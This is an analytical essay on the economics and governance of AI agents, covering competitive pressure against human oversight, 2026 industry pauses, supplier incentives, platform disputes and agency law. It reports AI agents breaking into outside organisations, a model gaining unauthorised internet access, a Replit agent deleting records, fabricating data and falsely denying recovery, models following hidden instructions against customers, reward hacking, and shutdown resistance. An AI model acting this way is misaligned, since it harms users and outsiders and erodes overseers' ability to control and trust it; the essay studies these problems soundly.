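In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how dangerous agents could spread even if nobody decided that the gain was worth the risk. They expect AI to become better and faster than people at decisions about investment, suppliers and the use of resources. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage, and some might be unable to compete. Investors would also prefer companies that can grow by copying software to companies that first have to train people.

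Suppose 90 out of 100 equally large firms keep close oversight and grow by 2 per cent a year, while the other ten hand their decisions to agents and grow by 12 per cent. After 25 years, the ten firms have 54 per cent of the market, even though no manager at the other 90 has been tempted or persuaded to follow them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect other incentives to favor agents too. Governments tax and regulate human work far more than AI work, so a human overseer costs an employer more than the wage. People also have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to take over, which could leave fewer people able to oversee the agents later.

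Much depends on how large the advantage is. If the ten firms grew by only 2.5 per cent a year, their share after 25 years would be 11 per cent, hardly more than at the start. The GitHub and McKinsey figures do not yet show that most firms gain a large, lasting advantage from agents. And if an agent's errors cost its owner money, competition will favour careful firms. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about harm that does not cost the owner money, such as people's gradual loss of influence over the economy.

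### Reputation, customers and regulators

A company that causes a disaster loses customers as well as whatever it pays in damages. If a disaster would destroy $1 billion of the firm's future profit, a 1 per cent chance of one has an expected cost of $10 million. The firm gains the same amount by launching, so the risk to its reputation alone could make it hold back.

This works only if people can trace the harm to the company. If thousands of firms' agents together reduce people's influence, nobody can say whose agent was responsible. Even when the responsible company is obvious, its competitors may suffer too. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Suppose an accident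 costs five companies $20 billion in sales, split equally. The careless company loses $4 billion and its competitors lose the other $16 billion, which gives those competitors a good commercial reason to want rules for everyone.

Reputation may have a stronger effect on recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but skilled researchers are scarce, so their preferences probably matter. Researchers can also damage a company's reputation when they leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that has had over 110 million views.

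Customers mainly protect themselves. The participants in *Choose Your Agent* who preferred an adviser to a delegate were protecting their own chips and had no reason to worry about anyone outside the game. People can boycott a product for the sake of others, but Kulveit and colleagues think boycotts would be less effective if AI took over much of the work people now do for a living, because consumers would have less to spend.

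A regulator can make every firm in a country hold back at once. But a country also bears only part of a worldwide harm. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so if the $50 million of expected harm were spread evenly, Americans would bear $2 million of it. A government that considered only its own residents would let the firm go ahead. Governments also fear falling behind each other, just as firms do. Regulation therefore leaves a coordination problem between countries, which may be easier to solve than the one between firms because few countries have companies that can build the most advanced models.

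### Dangerous agents and rising sales in 2026

These arguments were tested in 2026, when developers reported that their own agents were getting out of control. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and during the review that followed, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

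Customers kept buying, and Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 per cent in the third quarter, though this was slow by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames the slowdown on disappointing models, the handling of customers' data and a strong competing product, and does not mention fear of the agents. This growth does not prove that customers were indifferent to the break-ins, because sales might have grown faster without them. But most of the victims were outsiders, and Grace would expect buyers to give little weight to harm to outsiders.

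Many employees were worried, and by the end of July over 1,100 people at the leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) records the objection that the industry could in theory stop the work on its own. The signatories' position makes sense if they would hold back only when their rivals did too. However, signing requires little of them, so it is weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice.

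### The pauses and the shelved release

The companies also took steps that slowed some of their own work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

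Both companies had selfish reasons to stop. They had recently found their agents inside other people's systems, and they faced investigations, lawsuits and embarrassment. The pauses suggest that companies respond when an incident threatens them directly, but they don't show how companies would respond to harm that was slower or harder to trace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify.

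On 12 September Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within nine hours the heads of the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Competition, profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, though OpenAI had postponed its sale beyond 2026. Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic, Amodei's company, released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

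Later in September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

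OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access. If the incident of 20 September triggered the pause, it lasted at most eleven days. OpenAI later described the pause's "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but gave no figure.

The shelved release is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up planned sales. But a model that oversteps its authority is also a bad product. It might delete a customer's files or send an email that nobody approved, and the customer would blame OpenAI. We would expect even a company that cared only about its own customers to withhold such a model. A model that did exactly what customers asked but harmed other people would be a harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

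### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. It warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An expert on share offerings explained in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies routinely list many risks in a prospectus, and a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue. But this warning matched what Anthropic's leaders had been saying for years. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School observed that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

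Thezvi interprets Anthropic's investor prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless its models learned to improve their successors. This is an example of Grace's coordination problem.

Yet Anthropic did then slow down without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies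 are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, though smaller experiments continued.

This delay fits a simple version of Grace's argument less well than any other event of the year. But Anthropic had self-interested reasons for it, since the weights are probably its most valuable property and better alignment makes a model easier to sell.

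*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, so it had new products despite the delay. Still, the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

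### What companies would do if their rivals had to

Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to help build more capable ones. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that he wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all the leading companies. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted alone, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits its caution. The estimate is rough because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may extend them.

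OpenAI described the same difficulty on the same day. It said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. It wants shared standards so that more cautious companies are not disadvantaged, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

The companies may not be free to agree among themselves to slow down, because such an agreement between competitors could count as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of the UA.News article.

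Companies that ask for limits on AI may have commercial reasons as well as fear. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", rules that established firms obtain for their own benefit. Testing and audits are fixed costs. At $100 million a year, they would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, adds that slowing down would save the leading companies money, because each new model costs more than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture, which he says usually takes years and happens in private. Opponents of limits have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, who rejects the slowdown, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

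A company's private proposals are better evidence of whether it fears AI than its speeches, because a company that wanted to hold back smaller competitors might make the same speeches. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. In his November essay, Amodei proposed much wider powers and wanted states to remain free to go further. The company may have changed its mind in between, and one of its policy staff had promised to revise the part about state law.

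By early December, no new law had followed. The leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. According to the article that Ya Libnan reprinted, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones.

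## Whether the supplier's interests match the user's

A company that sells AI agents is itself an agent in the economist's sense. Customers pay it to get something done and can't watch most of the work, and the company earns more from some ways of doing that work than from others. Even an AI agent that did exactly what its supplier wanted could therefore serve the buyer badly, just as an estate agent who understands the housing market can still recommend the first offer against the seller's interests.

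### Who can see what

When the woman who wants a phone sends an agent to buy it, up to four parties take part. A developer trains the model, a business builds a shopping agent on it, the woman uses the agent, and a platform such as Amazon runs the shop where the agent buys the phone. One company can fill two of these roles.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Perplexity therefore gets pictures of pages from the user's own account, while the page requests Amazon receives come from the user's browser, much as if she were clicking herself.

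In general, the four parties know roughly this:

| | Can see | Usually can't see | Earns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Text and images that reach its model | Whether the purchase suited the user | Use of the model |
| Business selling the agent | The request, the steps and its own costs | How much the user values the result | Subscriptions, usage fees, perhaps commissions |
| User | The finished order, and the screen if she watches | Which model did the work, how much work it took, who else pays the supplier | – |
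| Platform | Activity in the user's account | Whether a person or an agent is shopping, unless the agent identifies itself | Sales and advertising |

The user is the principal, but she knows less about the work than the business she hired. She can judge a phone when it arrives, but she can't easily tell whether a better AI model would have found a cheaper one.

### Payment by the token

Sreenivas and Larson (2026) argue in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that charging by the token, which they call the current standard for selling access to models, creates a severe moral hazard. A supplier paid this way earns more when its model gives long answers or reasons needlessly about simple problems, and it can save money by secretly running a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson also cite an argument by Yuheng Bu and Yueyuan Ma that token prices give suppliers too little reason to make an effort the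 buyer can't see.

Suppose a supplier pays 2 cents per thousand tokens and charges 3. An answer that takes 10,000 tokens costs the user 30 cents and earns the supplier 10. If the agent uses 40,000 tokens for the same answer, the user pays $1.20 and the supplier earns 40 cents. The bill is accurate, but the user cannot tell that three quarters of it was unnecessary, because a harder problem might have required the extra 30,000 tokens to get the right answer.

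A supplier can increase its profit by secretly switching to a weaker model. Suppose a job costs the supplier $1.00 on a strong model and the user pays $1.20 for it. If a weak model can do the job for $0.20, switching without telling the user raises the supplier's profit from $0.20 to $1.00.

Two companies that supply the same agent can have opposite incentives. A developer that charges a shopping business by the token earns more when the agent reasons at length. If the shopping business charges its users a flat monthly fee, every extra token reduces its profit, so it would prefer the agent to stop early. The user may get too much reasoning or too little, depending on which company controls the settings.

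### Payment for success

Paying only for jobs that succeed gives the supplier a reason to care about quality, but the price may have to be high for that reason to be strong enough. Suppose the supplier can use a strong model that costs $1.00 per job and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or a weak one that costs $0.20 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The user values a success at $10 and can see whether the job succeeded, but not which model the supplier used.

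1. At a price of P per success, the supplier expects to earn 0.9P − 1.00 with the strong model and 0.7P − 0.20 with the weak one.
2. The strong model earns at least as much when 0.2P ≥ 0.80, so the supplier picks it only if P is $4 or more.
3. At $4, the user expects to gain 0.9 × (10 − 4) = $5.40 per job, and the supplier earns 3.60 − 1.00 = $2.60.
4. If the user settles for the weak model, she need only cover its cost, which takes about 29 cents per success. She then expects to gain 7.00 − 0.20 = $6.80, and the supplier breaks even.

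The user gets $6.80 per job with the weak model and $5.40 with the strong one. But the strong model creates more total value, $8.00 per job against $6.80, because it adds $2.00 of expected success for 80 cents of extra cost. A user who could see which model the supplier ran would pay $1.00 for the strong one and keep the $8.00.

The $2.60 that the supplier earns at the higher price is agency rent. The supplier would run the strong model for its cost of $1.00, but the user has to pay an average of $3.60 so that the supplier has no reason to switch models. If she refuses to pay this rent and buys the weak model, she and the supplier together lose $1.20 of value per job.

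Competition doesn't remove the rent in the usual way. A rival could offer the same service for $2 per success, but at that price it would earn $1.20 per job with the weak model and only 80 cents with the strong one. A buyer who understood the supplier's costs would therefore take the low price as a sign that the rival was using the weak model.

A contract with penalties could remove the conflict of interest. If the supplier received $1.40 for each success and paid the user $2.60 for each failure, the supplier would break even with either model, and the user would keep all $8.00 if the supplier used the strong one. But the supplier would have to accept a loss on every failed job, including those that failed through bad luck, and suppliers' liability terms may rule that out.

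Buyers with many similar jobs can more easily tell which model they are getting, because they can count how often it succeeds. Out of 100 jobs, the strong model will almost never succeed fewer than 80 times, and the weak one will reach 80 only about 2 per cent of the time. A company that sends an agent a hundred support questions a day would notice a complete switch to the weak model within a day or so. It would take far longer to notice a supplier that used the weak model for one job in ten, since that lowers the success rate only from 90 to 88 per cent. The woman buying one phone can't make this check, though she may benefit if reviewers test the agent.

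A supplier can use a cheaper model without harming the user if a job is so easy that both models always succeed. Sending that job to the weaker model saves the supplier 80 cents. But the supplier decides which jobs count as easy, and it saves the same 80 cents when it is wrong.

### The point at which a supplier switches

Sreenivas and Larson generalise this problem by letting the supplier choose both the model and the number of tokens. The buyer offers a share α of the value of the work. The quality of the work rises with the number of tokens x, quickly at first and then more slowly:

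q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

M is the best the model can do with unlimited tokens, and k measures how fast it gets there. With a cost of c per token, the supplier chooses x to maximise αq(x) − cx. It does nothing unless α exceeds

τ = c / (Mk),

which is the cost of the very first token divided by the value that token adds. Above τ, the supplier keeps adding tokens until the next one would cost more than its share of the improvement.

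Offering the supplier a larger share gets more effort but leaves the buyer less of the result. If only one model is available, her best offer is a share equal to the square root of τ. If τ is 4 per cent, she offers 20 per cent, and the supplier takes the work to 80 per cent of the model's best. Someone who owned the model and kept all the value would have taken it to 96 per cent. By these formulas, the loss is about 11.5 per cent of the value the two could have created.

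With two models, the supplier usually starts using the cheap one at a lower share than the expensive one would require. As the buyer raises her offer, the supplier spends more tokens on the cheap model until the offer reaches a threshold, θ, then switches abruptly to the expensive one. A buyer who offers slightly less than θ therefore pays nearly the full price of the better model but gets the worse one. In the dollar example, the threshold is $4, or 40 per cent of the $10 that a success is worth.

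Sometimes no affordable share reaches the threshold at which the supplier would use the more expensive AI model. In the basic version of the economic model, this happens only when the expensive AI model isn't worth its extra cost to anyone, so the supplier's refusal to use it does no harm. In other cases, the more expensive AI model needs so many fewer tokens that the supplier prefers it at every share, and the buyer and supplier want the same thing.

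Sreenivas and Larson checked whether real models fit the formulas by measuring how six small ones improved with more tokens on mathematics problems and on exam questions from many subjects. They then used a learning program as the supplier. In one pairing, the larger model could solve up to 82 per cent of the mathematics problems but cost four times as much per token as the smaller one, which could solve up to 50 per cent. The formulas predicted a switch at a share of 37 per cent, and the program switched at 41 per cent.

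On the fitted values for that pairing, the buyer should pay for the better model. If she gives the supplier a 37 per cent share, it solves about 70 per cent of the problems and she keeps value equal to 45 per cent of a perfect score. If she gives it about 14 per cent, the share that best suits the smaller model, it solves 43 per cent and she keeps only 37 per cent of a perfect score. The user in the dollar example reached the opposite conclusion because her strong model was only a little better than the weak one.

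These tests show that the mathematics describes how small models behave, and that a program can learn to exploit the contract. They don't show how often suppliers switch models in practice. Sreenivas and Larson set the prices themselves, and for most pairings they chose prices at which a switch would occur. They also assume that checking an answer costs nothing, which is true for a mathematics problem with a known solution but not for most work that people pay for.

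### Seats, tokens and results

Businesses also buy software by the seat, paying a fixed fee for each person who uses it. The table compares the three ways of charging for 100 jobs a month, using the same two models. It assumes the supplier charges $200 a month for a seat, $1.20 per job for tokens whichever model it uses, or $4 per success.

| | Supplier's profit, strong model | Supplier's profit, weak model | User's gain, strong model | User's gain, weak model |
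|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the seat | $100 | $180 | $700 | $500 |
| By the token | $20 | $100 | $780 | $580 |
| By the result | $260 | $260 | $540 | $420 |

Only charging per result stops the supplier from gaining by switching models. But a user who pays per result gains $540 even when she gets the strong model, less than the $580 she would gain by paying for tokens and being cheated every time. In this example, protecting quality this way costs her more than it is worth. It could easily be worth the price if the strong model succeeded much more often or if failures did damage.

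A fixed fee per seat also gives the supplier a reason to cap heavy users or slow them down, because the supplier profits most from customers who hardly use the product. Its main reason to provide good work is the hope that the customer will renew, which may be enough when customers notice bad work within the month.

A supplier can charge by the result only if both sides can tell whether the agent succeeded. Sreenivas and Larson mention Devin, which software teams use to fix bugs, and Harvey, which law firms use for due diligence, the examination of a company before someone buys it. A software team can test a bug fix the same afternoon, but a law firm may learn only years later that the agent missed a clause in a contract. Charging the firm per document reviewed instead would reward speed.

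### Advertising and commissions

The supplier of a shopping agent can earn money from shops as well as from the user. It then has two clients who want different things.

Suppose the woman's phone costs 360 euros at one shop and 380 at another, and only the more expensive shop pays the agent's supplier a 5 per cent commission. If the agent sends her there, the supplier earns 19 euros and she pays 20 euros more. If every shop paid 5 per cent, the rate would not favour any shop, but the supplier would still earn 2 euros more from a 400-euro phone than from a 360-euro one. A shop could also pay the supplier to be the agent's default, and that payment could bias the choice without appearing in any single order.

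An AI tool can be biased in the same way, by listing the more expensive shop first or leaving the cheaper one out. But a user who sees five offers can at least compare them, and she may know of a sixth. With an agent, she sees only a confirmation that it bought a phone under her limit of 400 euros, as she asked. To find out that she overpaid by 20 euros, she would have to repeat the search she delegated to save time.

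Online shops have their own reasons to influence what a customer sees. When Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, Perplexity replied that Amazon's real concern was advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its adverts, according to *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* in The Indian Express. Amazon has alleged that Muse, the assistant Meta launched in September 2026, bypasses the personalised parts of its pages, so that customers see products chosen without regard to their shopping history.

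Both companies say they are defending the shopper, and both have money at stake. An agent that skips sponsored products and finds the cheapest identical item saves the user money but costs the shop advertising revenue. If the agent ignores the user's past orders, it may buy ink that doesn't fit their printer. Amazon also argued in court that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, the appeals judges found this evidence of harm comparatively weak and abstract. But they were deciding whether to ban the Assistant during the lawsuit, and did not compare what shoppers paid with and without it.

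### A test with two masters

*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) was an early test of what a model does when a company and a customer want different things. Phelps and Ranson argue that AI safety researchers too often assume one designer and one machine. A commercial model has a maker and millions of users with different values, so training it to share one set of values guarantees conflict with some users. OpenAI had used the judgements of only 40 contractors to align GPT-3.5.

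In the experiment, the model worked as a shopping assistant and was told to act in the customer's best interests. Its instructions also said that it represented the oil company Shell, was deeply committed to Shell's profits and believed in fossil fuels. The customer had $50,000 to spend on a vehicle and strongly preferred an electric one for environmental reasons, but was open to others. The shop had a Tesla Model 3 for $40,000 and a Porsche Cayenne for $50,000. The model had to choose one and explain why.

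Phelps and Ranson also varied whether the customer, the company, both or neither would read the explanation. They ran each version 30 times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at two levels of randomness.

GPT-4 bought the Porsche in 233 of 240 runs. GPT-3.5 bought the Tesla almost every time when the company would not see its explanation, but chose the Porsche in 62 to 77 per cent of recorded choices when the company would see it. Whether the customer could also read the explanation made little difference. About a quarter of GPT-3.5's runs in which the company would not see the explanation produced no recorded choice, so it is less certain that the model favoured the customer in that condition.

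A second scenario replaced Shell with OpenAI and its ethical guidelines. The customer wanted to rent a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy, and both models chose the comedy every time. Many people would approve, and a supplier may have good reasons to override a buyer. But the power to refuse requests, which a seller of agents needs to some degree, also lets it put an oil company's interests ahead of the user's.

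The Shell instructions were extreme, and Phelps and Ranson meant them to stand in for values that a developer would normally instil by training. The result therefore shows that a business could turn these models against a customer with a paragraph of text the customer never saw, not that the models had any attachment to Shell of their own. The newer model also followed that text more reliably. Both models are now obsolete, so the percentages are of little use for judging current products, but a model that follows instructions better helps users only if the instructions serve their interests.

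Phelps and Ranson suggest limiting what the supplier can hide, as regulators do with banks, and using outside incentives, such as bonuses, to align interests. GPT-3.5's results give mixed support for disclosure. When the model wrote an explanation for the customer, it acted in her interest only if the company wasn't also reading it.

### When the platform can shut an agent out

Even a loyal agent is of little use if the shop refuses to deal with it. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a user may use an agent inside her own account. They define a delegation right as her right to let software do what she may already do by hand in that account. She must be able to withdraw this permission, the account remains hers, and the agent gets no powers that she lacks. The right doesn't give anyone ownership of the platform or a claim to unlimited data.

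The argument rests on the economic problem of hold-up. Users adapt an agent to a particular platform by teaching it their preferences and building workflows around it, and the supplier spends money to make it work reliably there. Much of this investment is useless anywhere else. Once it has been made, a platform that can block the agent can demand a large part of the benefit. If users and the supplier foresee this, they invest less to begin with.

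Suppose an agent adapted to one shop would be worth $60, but the user and supplier would first have to spend a total of $45. Zhang and Xu split the benefit using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join.

1. If the agent can't run without the platform's consent, all three parties are indispensable and each gets a third, or $20. The user and supplier together get $40 for their $45, so they don't build the agent, and $15 of net value is lost.
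2. If the user has a protected right to use the agent, she and the supplier can get the $60 without the platform's consent. They spend the $45 and gain $15.
3. Now suppose the agent also does $20 of harm to other people, for instance by overloading the site or exposing their data. The user and supplier still gain $15, but everyone together loses $5.
4. Suppose a safety measure that costs $5 would reduce this harm to $4. The supplier has little reason to pay for it. If the law protects only agents that include it, the user and supplier still gain $10, and everyone together gains $6.

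Step 4 is a simple version of what Zhang and Xu call certified delegation. A platform could not refuse an agent merely because it is a machine if the agent met standards such as user authorisation, auditable records, request limits and minimal data use. The platform could still block agents that failed. Much would depend on who wrote the standards, because a platform that wrote them could require things that only its own agent provides.

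The right answer also varies between platforms. A shopping agent mostly saves its user time and money, but an agent inside a messaging account reads messages from people who never agreed to it. Zhang and Xu give more weight to the platform's control in the messaging case, using a dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao as their example. They support the comparison with simulations they call illustrative, so their model can explain why a veto discourages investment but can't measure how much investment it has prevented.

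A veto can also divide the supplier's loyalty. A supplier that needs a shop's permission may have to promise something in return, such as showing the shop's adverts or favouring its products. The agent would then work on more sites but serve the user less well on each.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

American courts have started to decide how far the law supports this veto. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, after asking it to stop. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended that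 order about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on whether agents may use online platforms for their users. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The judges held that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's servers only received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back to it. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

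The judges called the Assistant a tool because the statute applies to persons. By the definitions used here, it is an agent, since it navigates the site and places orders. Calling it a tool legally attributes its actions to the user, which protects the supplier from one kind of lawsuit. But only the supplier could see the details of those actions.

The ruling leaves platforms other options. It covers only the two hacking laws, so Amazon can still sue over its terms of service. The court also decided only who was likely to win on the evidence so far. Cooley points out that the outcome could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose supplier's servers contact the shop directly. Suppliers therefore have a legal reason to run their agents through the customer's computer, even though an agent that shopped overnight from the supplier's servers, while the customer's laptop was off,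 would be more convenient for the customer.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the appeals ruling had not obliged Amazon to let any agent in, and on 20 September it began to block Muse, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes a message telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent had violated conditions they had agreed to as customers.

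Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an app that lists restaurants and takes a cut of each order. It fits Muse less well if the agent only does what a customer could do by hand with her own account, which is the case Zhang and Xu have in mind.

Amazon also said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. A shopper has no practical way to check which company is right, and the message on her screen would have been the same whether the block protected her passwords or mainly protected Amazon's business.

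On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

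A supplier that wants to adapt its agent to Amazon therefore still doesn't know whether a court will hold it liable, and Amazon may block the agent anyway. The supplier can reduce the risk by building an agent that works tolerably on many sites instead of very well on one, or by offering only a tool that finds the phone and leaves the purchase to the user.

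## Why instructions and measures fail to pin an AI agent down

Even if a supplier has no reason to cheat its customers, the AI agent it sells can act against their interests. Economists usually ask what an agent gains by doing so, but an AI system has no wages, no career and no fear of dismissal. The owner selling her house could improve her estate agent's advice by changing the commission. If she paid 20 per cent of anything above 400,000 euros, a sale at 410,000 would earn the agent 2,000 euros more than the first offer, instead of 200 more, and another month of viewings might then be worth the agent's time. But the woman buying a phone can't make her shopping agent more careful by promising it a share of the savings.

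What the shopping agent does can still differ from what she wants, for three reasons:

- Its training may have rewarded something slightly different. If the developer rewarded low prices, the agent will tend to pick cheap phones with poor warranties.
- It may lack information. If it doesn't know that she is moving house on Friday, it will send the phone to her old address.
- Her instructions may be too loose. A phone that costs one euro, with a two-year contract at 40 euros a month, is also "under 400 euros".

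A training reward resembles pay, but it changes the system itself by adjusting the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the change remains after the rewards stop. A bonus only changes which action suits an employee best, without changing what the employee wants. The developer usually controls training, so the woman can influence the agent only through her instructions.

### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

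Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the three usual legal and economic methods of controlling agents suit people better than software.

Incentives work by appealing to self-interest. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots maximise whatever their makers program them to maximise, which need not be money. A developer could build a shopping agent that values its own bank balance, but it would then have a reason to keep its user's savings, which is the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent.

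Monitoring an AI agent is difficult because it may work faster than anyone can follow and take steps that nobody would expect. If the agent outperforms the people monitoring it, they may also be unable to judge its work. A firm can use other AI agents as monitors, but these can fail in the same ways, and people may trust the arrangement too much. Someone still has to act on the problems that monitoring finds.

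Enforcement means ending the relationship, imposing penalties or damaging the agent's reputation. Fines and prison don't deter a system that values neither money nor freedom. A developer could make the system value its freedom, but it would then have a reason to resist being switched off. Switching off an agent that has no such reason can still disrupt a hospital or a power company that depends on it.

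Some of these comparisons favour software, though. A firm can record everything an agent does, give it the same task a hundred times before relying on it, and replace it within an hour, none of which it can do with an employee. But the firm loses deterrence. A bookkeeper who sees a colleague dismissed for fraud may become more careful, whereas removing one copy of a program doesn't change the other copies. And if 10,000 firms use the same model, the same fault may affect its work for all of them.

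### A failure of neither motivation nor skill

Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. Human agents mostly cause harm through poor motivation, as when a chief executive enriches himself at the shareholders' expense. With AI agents, he thinks the problem is often a lack of competence. A customer service agent may give wrong information about a company's policy because it has never encountered a situation like the caller's.

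An incident at Replit, a company that sells an AI coding agent, doesn't fit either description well. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells it from a report in Fortune. An investor was using the agent to build a program on top of a database of business contacts, and had written his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 records of users who did not exist. When the investor asked whether he could recover the data, the agent falsely told him he couldn't.

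The deletion might have been a simple blunder. But a system that can produce 4,000 plausible records does not lack ordinary skill, and it had no job or reputation to protect. It may have learned in training that complete-looking output earns a reward, and so invented records when real data were missing. Huang's account isn't enough to confirm this. She writes that the agent invented the records to cover the damage, but that is an interpretation, and the false answer about recovery may have been a bad guess.

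The remedy for an agent's failure depends on the cause. A better model should help if the agent lacks skill, but it may do more harm if training has rewarded the wrong thing, because it is better at getting the reward. Kolt cites a 2022 paper by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable agents often scored higher on a faulty measure and lower on what the designers wanted.

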